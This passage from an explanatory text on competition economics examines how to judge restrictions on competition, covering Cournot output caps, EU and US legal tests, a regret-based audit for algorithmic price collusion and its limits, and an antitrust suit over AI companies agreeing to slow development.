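Each firm earns nothing under the minimum of 54 units, so if the rule allows a firm to shut down, it loses nothing by doing so. The remaining firm would then make 54 units and charge the monopoly price of 66. The firm that left would have no reason to return, because it would again earn nothing by making 54 units. Oesterle and Sharon score a rule by its worst equilibrium, so a 54-unit minimum that allows shutdowns scores 4,374, the same as the cap. A minimum of 50 gives up only 32 of the total surplus and avoids this problem, because a returning firm would earn 200.

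The designer also needs to know the firms' costs. If a unit really costs 22 to make, a minimum of 54 makes each firm lose 540 a round, and even a minimum of 50 makes it lose 100. A designer who isn't sure of the cost should choose a lower minimum. At 45 units each, the firms would still make a profit at either cost, and buyers would pay 30 instead of 48.

### Who counts, and for how much

Total surplus counts a dollar the same whoever ends up with it. By our calculation, the cap beats having no rule only if a dollar of profit counts more than 3.5 times as much as a dollar of the buyers' money. If profit counts exactly twice as much, the best total output is 72 units, which the firms already make without any rule.

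A designer who counts only the buyers makes the opposite mistake. Consumer surplus is highest if the firms make 120 units and give them away. Buyers then gain 7,200 and the firms lose 1,440, so the total is lower than at a price of 12. In this model, giving buyers even slightly more weight than firms leads to a price below cost. A designer who wants to favour buyers should therefore require that the firms at least break even.

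Suppose that making each unit causes pollution that does 54 worth of harm to the neighbours. The cap of 27 is then the best possible rule. Compared with no rule, the firms still gain 324 and the buyers still lose 1,134, but the neighbours avoid 972 worth of harm, so the total rises by 162. The cap is better than no rule whenever the harm per unit is above 45. A useful restriction can therefore make sellers richer and buyers poorer, so those two effects aren't enough to identify a cartel.

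Even in this case, a tax would divide the money better than the cap. With a tax of 27 per unit, two competing firms would make 27 units each and buyers would again pay 66, but the public would collect 1,458 of the 2,916 that the firms keep under the cap. Protecting the neighbours does not seem to require letting the firms keep all of it.

One practical way to find the people who matter is to ask who was using what the restriction removes. The Cournot cap eliminates 18 units that buyers wanted. By contrast, the FCC's bidding menu removed odd dollar amounts that mainly helped bidders send messages and were of no use to taxpayers.

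### Legal tests for a justified restriction

Competition law has long distinguished harmful restrictions from useful ones. Its tests apply mainly to agreements between companies, but a designer can also use them as a checklist for rules that no company agreed to.

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. Its third paragraph makes an exception if the companies can prove four things:

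- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The original Cournot cap fails immediately because it produces no benefit to share. If the firms pollute, the cap has a benefit, but the firms would still have to explain why a milder agreement, such as one to install filters, would not achieve the same benefit.

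A restriction on what companies may sell can pass these tests. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Shoppers lost some of the cheapest machines, but they could expect to recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost. The makers could still compete on price.

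The Commission's 2023 guidelines limit how much such wider benefits count by requiring that the people who benefit substantially overlap with the buyers who pay more. If the Cournot firms' neighbours never buy the product, their gain would carry little weight under the guidelines, whereas an economist adding up total surplus would count it in full. The overlap requirement protects buyers from paying for other people's benefits, but it can also block agreements that do more good than harm.

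*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that American courts apply a per se rule to some practices, such as price fixing and dividing up markets, treating them as illegal without examining their effects. For most other restrictions, courts use the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court introduced in 1911, and look at the restriction's purpose, its effects and the market around it. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

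Some restrictions are lawful because they make a legitimate deal possible. Someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another one across the street. The promise limits competition, but without it few people would buy the bakery. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint, and it has to be subordinate to the main deal and reasonably necessary for it. William Howard Taft, then a judge, set out the idea in an 1898 case against a group of pipe makers. The pipe makers lost because their agreement had no purpose beyond limiting competition among themselves, and the two Cournot firms would lose for the same reason.

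Courts have even allowed sellers to set a price together. Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) and a similar organisation, ASCAP, each sold broadcasters a blanket licence covering all its members' songs for a single fee. The television network CBS sued them for price fixing. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule. A broadcaster could hardly negotiate with thousands of composers separately, so the blanket licence was partly a new product that no composer could offer alone. Composers also remained free to license their own songs directly. An appeals court later upheld the licence under the rule of reason.

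The BMI case suggests that designers check whether the agents need the restriction to produce something new, and whether anyone can avoid it by dealing with one agent directly. Shared rent-setting software is harder to justify than BMI on the first point, because a landlord can rent out an apartment without its rivals' help.

A good motive alone doesn't make a restriction on competition lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court answered that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

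### Why a high price or a price war proves little

Investigators often have to judge agents by their behaviour because nobody wrote the restriction down. A high price is an obvious warning sign, but it has many innocent causes. In the Cournot game, two firms that each make 27 units and charge 66 are colluding if a unit costs 12, but competing fully if it costs 39.

The seller may also be mistaken. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) compares a price leader, which charges a high price because it expects others to follow, with an ignorant seller, which does so for no good reason. Their prices can look identical. The language-model sellers that stayed at 3.00 while most of their customers left seem closer to the ignorant seller.

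Punishment is just as hard to recognise. Suppose the two Cournot firms have each been making 27 units and one raises its output to 40.5. If the other firm does what is most profitable for itself that round, it raises its own output to 33.75. The price drops sharply, and an observer might mistake this ordinary competition for retaliation.

A response is more suspicious if it costs the firm money in the short run. If the second firm makes 45 units instead of 33.75, it gives up about 127 of that round's profit, which would make sense as a punishment. But the extra output could also be an error, and the Q-learning programs discussed earlier cut their prices even when a rival had raised its own. An investigator would still have to show that the response keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable.

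### The regret test

A more direct approach is to check whether a seller is passing up profit that a competitor would take. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turn this into a statistical test. Suppose a seller with unit cost c charges p_t in round t, and would have sold x_t(p) units at any other price p, given its rivals' prices. Its regret over T rounds is

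R(c) = the highest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)].

A replacement rule σ assigns a substitute to each price. For example, it might replace every price of 10 with 9 but leave every price of 7 unchanged. The formula gives how much more the seller would have earned per round by following the best such rule. This is swap regret, the strict form of regret that Onger and Foscari used for market makers.

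For a firm that always makes the same choice, regret equals D − C from the repeated-game condition, so it is 182 for each Cournot firm that voluntarily holds its output at 27. A seller that competes well should have regret close to zero once it has had time to learn.

The weaker kind of regret, which compares a seller's prices with a single fixed price, can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random number between 0 and 1, and competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose both sellers charge 0.66 instead, except that the first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30.

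We calculate that the first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price for all buyers would earn it more than about 0.177, so it passes the weaker test. But it would earn about 0.191 if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the low price for the other buyers. Swap regret counts this improvement, while still allowing the seller to use what it knows about buyers, which is not collusion in itself. Hotels that all charge more on busy nights would pass the swap regret test if each price were the best reply to that night's market.

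### What a seller has to record

An auditor can see what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The test uses random price trials to estimate those missing sales. In every round, the seller records its price, its sales and the probability that its program gave to each possible price. The auditor then divides the sales by the probability of the price charged, and counts zero for every other price in that round.

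For example, suppose a program charges 5 in a random tenth of rounds and sells 6 units each time. The auditor records 6/0.1 = 60 for those rounds and 0 for the rest. These average to 6, the correct number of units sold per round at that price. The auditor doesn't need the program's source code or any data from rivals.

Because the regulator may not know the seller's cost, the test uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look most competitive. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target level. If a seller has experimented too little, the margin of error is large and it fails. Almost any good pricing program can collect the necessary data by occasionally choosing a price at random, which reduces profit slightly.

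The test needs a great deal of data. For k possible prices, a highest price of p̄, a margin of error of ε, a minimum probability π for every price and an error rate of α, the sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 × (k × p̄/ε)² × (1/π + 1)² × ln(2k²/α).

Suppose there are only two prices, the program tries each at least 10% of the time, and the auditor wants a margin of error of 5% of the highest price with 95% confidence. By our calculation, the audit needs about 2 million rounds, which would take 269 years at a petrol station that changed its price 20 times a day. With 15 prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, the audit needs about 17 billion rounds.

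These are upper bounds, and a better method may need much less. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think the test better suits online markets with very frequent sales. That seems right, and it rules out using the test on most shops and landlords for now.

The 2025 version of the test is also less demanding about untried prices. The original required every price to have some chance of being chosen, so a shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 would fail. The 2025 version allows untried prices but assumes that sales at each would have been as high as possible. Since buyers don't buy more when the price rises, that maximum is what the seller sold at the nearest lower price it tried. A seller therefore gains no advantage in the test from never having tried a small price cut. This is useful if high prices persist because pricing programs never learn that undercutting is profitable.

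### What the test can miss

A seller can pass a regret test by making its costs look higher than they are. In the Cournot game, when two firms each make 27 units, each firm's regret is ((39 − c)/2)², where c is its unit cost. A regulator that knows the cost is 12 finds a regret of about 182. If the regulator accepts that the cost might be as high as 30, the regret falls to about 20, and if it accepts 39, the regret is zero and the cartel passes.

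This can happen without any deception. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated Q-learning programs that were given their true costs and still settled on high prices. The audit detected the programs when the range of possible costs was narrow but not when it was wide. The researchers suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, as they would under the rule of reason. Vendors of pricing software could also record the costs that sellers enter.

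The test can't detect information that a seller ignores, either. Suppose two hotels know that Tuesdays are quiet but agree never to offer a Tuesday discount. Each charges the same price all week, so the auditor compares that price only with other prices charged all week. The hotels pass the test if their price is the best of those.

Prices can also rise noticeably when regret is small. In the earlier example of two shops that reprice at different speeds, the fast shop has no regret. The slow shop could have earned 2.4 more by charging 7.11 instead of 8, but that is only 1.6% of its profit. A test with a normal tolerance would probably pass both shops.

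The auditor also needs to check every seller in a market. The learning program that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied would pass the audit, but Hartline and colleagues point out that the rival exploiting it would fail.

Some innocent sellers would fail too, because a badly written program has high regret even if it charges too little. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good programs are easy to obtain. They propose making failure illegal in itself, like price fixing. That would be harsh on a new shop that deliberately loses money for a month to win regular customers, since the formula counts only the profit from each round, not any effect on later sales.

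The regret test offers an answer to an old legal problem. US courts generally do not punish tacit collusion without an agreement, partly because they don't know what to order firms to do instead. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1988 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could tell a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The test requires almost that, because it compares each price with the best reply to what rivals are charging now. Some existing programs can meet this standard.

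### Auditing behaviour under a restriction

An auditor who counts only the permitted actions will find no regret under the Cournot cap. Likewise, two dealers who can choose only a markup of 0.1 or 0.8 have no regret when both charge 0.8. If the auditor also counts 0.79, each dealer has a regret of 0.39. The refined test lets a regulator count every price up to a maximum, including prices that aren't on the seller's menu. An audit of a restricted market should do this, because otherwise it checks whether sellers compete within the rule but not the rule itself.

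Agents can also have high regret without harming anyone. In the two-player version of the road game, the players do well when neither takes the shortcut. Each could gain at least 2 by taking it alone, so both have regret and a regret test would flag them, even though their restraint hurts nobody. The test can show that agents are passing up individual gains, but someone still has to work out whether outsiders lose as a result.

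A general definition of collusion therefore has to cover more than prices. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) formally defines collusion between learning agents in partially observable stochastic games. In these games, the agents' actions change the situation over time, partly by chance, and each agent sees only some of what is happening. Such games could describe delivery robots or bidders as well as shops. The paper also gives theoretical and experimental support for three ways to change a game so that agents collude less. With this kind of approach, a designer can change what agents observe or earn, as well as which actions they may take.

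### A road, a cap and a petrol rule

The table applies these tests to three restrictions from earlier sections.

| | Closed road | Cap of 27 units | Noon rule for petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Most drivers | The two firms | Stations, and drivers who value a predictable price |
| Who may lose | Drivers on certain other trips | Buyers | Drivers who pay higher margins |
| Benefit beyond higher profits | Shorter trips | None | Prices that are easier to follow |
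| Milder alternative | A toll on the link | No rule | Better price information |
| What regret within the rule shows | Drivers choose sensible routes | Nothing wrong, although buyers lose | Little, because one price limits later ones |

Closing the road passes the test if the drivers who save time outnumber those with longer trips by enough, which a traffic authority can measure. The authority should also consider letting a few cars through, since the total payoff in the two-player game is highest when exactly one player takes the shortcut. That player could pay a toll that compensates the other.

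The cap fails unless making the product harms someone outside the market. Even then, the tax would lead to the same output and give the public half of the firms' profit.

The noon rule is harder to judge. It made prices more predictable, but petrol margins rose by an estimated 5.7 cents a litre, or about €2.30 before tax on a 40-litre tank. The rule is worthwhile for a driver only if knowing when to fill up is worth at least that much, or if finding the cheap hours more easily saves them more. This seems unlikely for people who have to buy in the afternoon. Germany could also try Austria's approach of publishing only the cheaper half of stations' prices.

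### An agreement to slow AI development

Agreements among AI companies to slow down for safety are much harder to judge. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action that accuses the four companies of an illegal agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept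 that each company is free to slow down on its own. But a company may be unable to do so if its rivals keep going. In July, senior staff at several laboratories had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If racing endangers people outside the market, the companies resemble the polluting Cournot firms, and an agreement to do less could leave people better off overall. A writer in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages laboratories from working together on safety.

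The subscribers, however, argue that slower progress makes what they pay for less valuable. An agreement could also protect the leading companies from competition, and the Trump administration dismissed their request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Under the engineers' case, a court may also refuse to weigh safety against lost competition. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised this point. Most of the panel opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. Counting everyone means including both the subscribers and the people at risk, and estimates of that risk vary enormously. The companies would therefore have a stronger case if they could name a specific danger and show that they could not reduce it by acting separately.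 Shared safety tests, or a pause on one dangerous capability that outsiders can verify, would be easier to defend than an agreement about the general pace of progress, because the companies could still compete on everything else.
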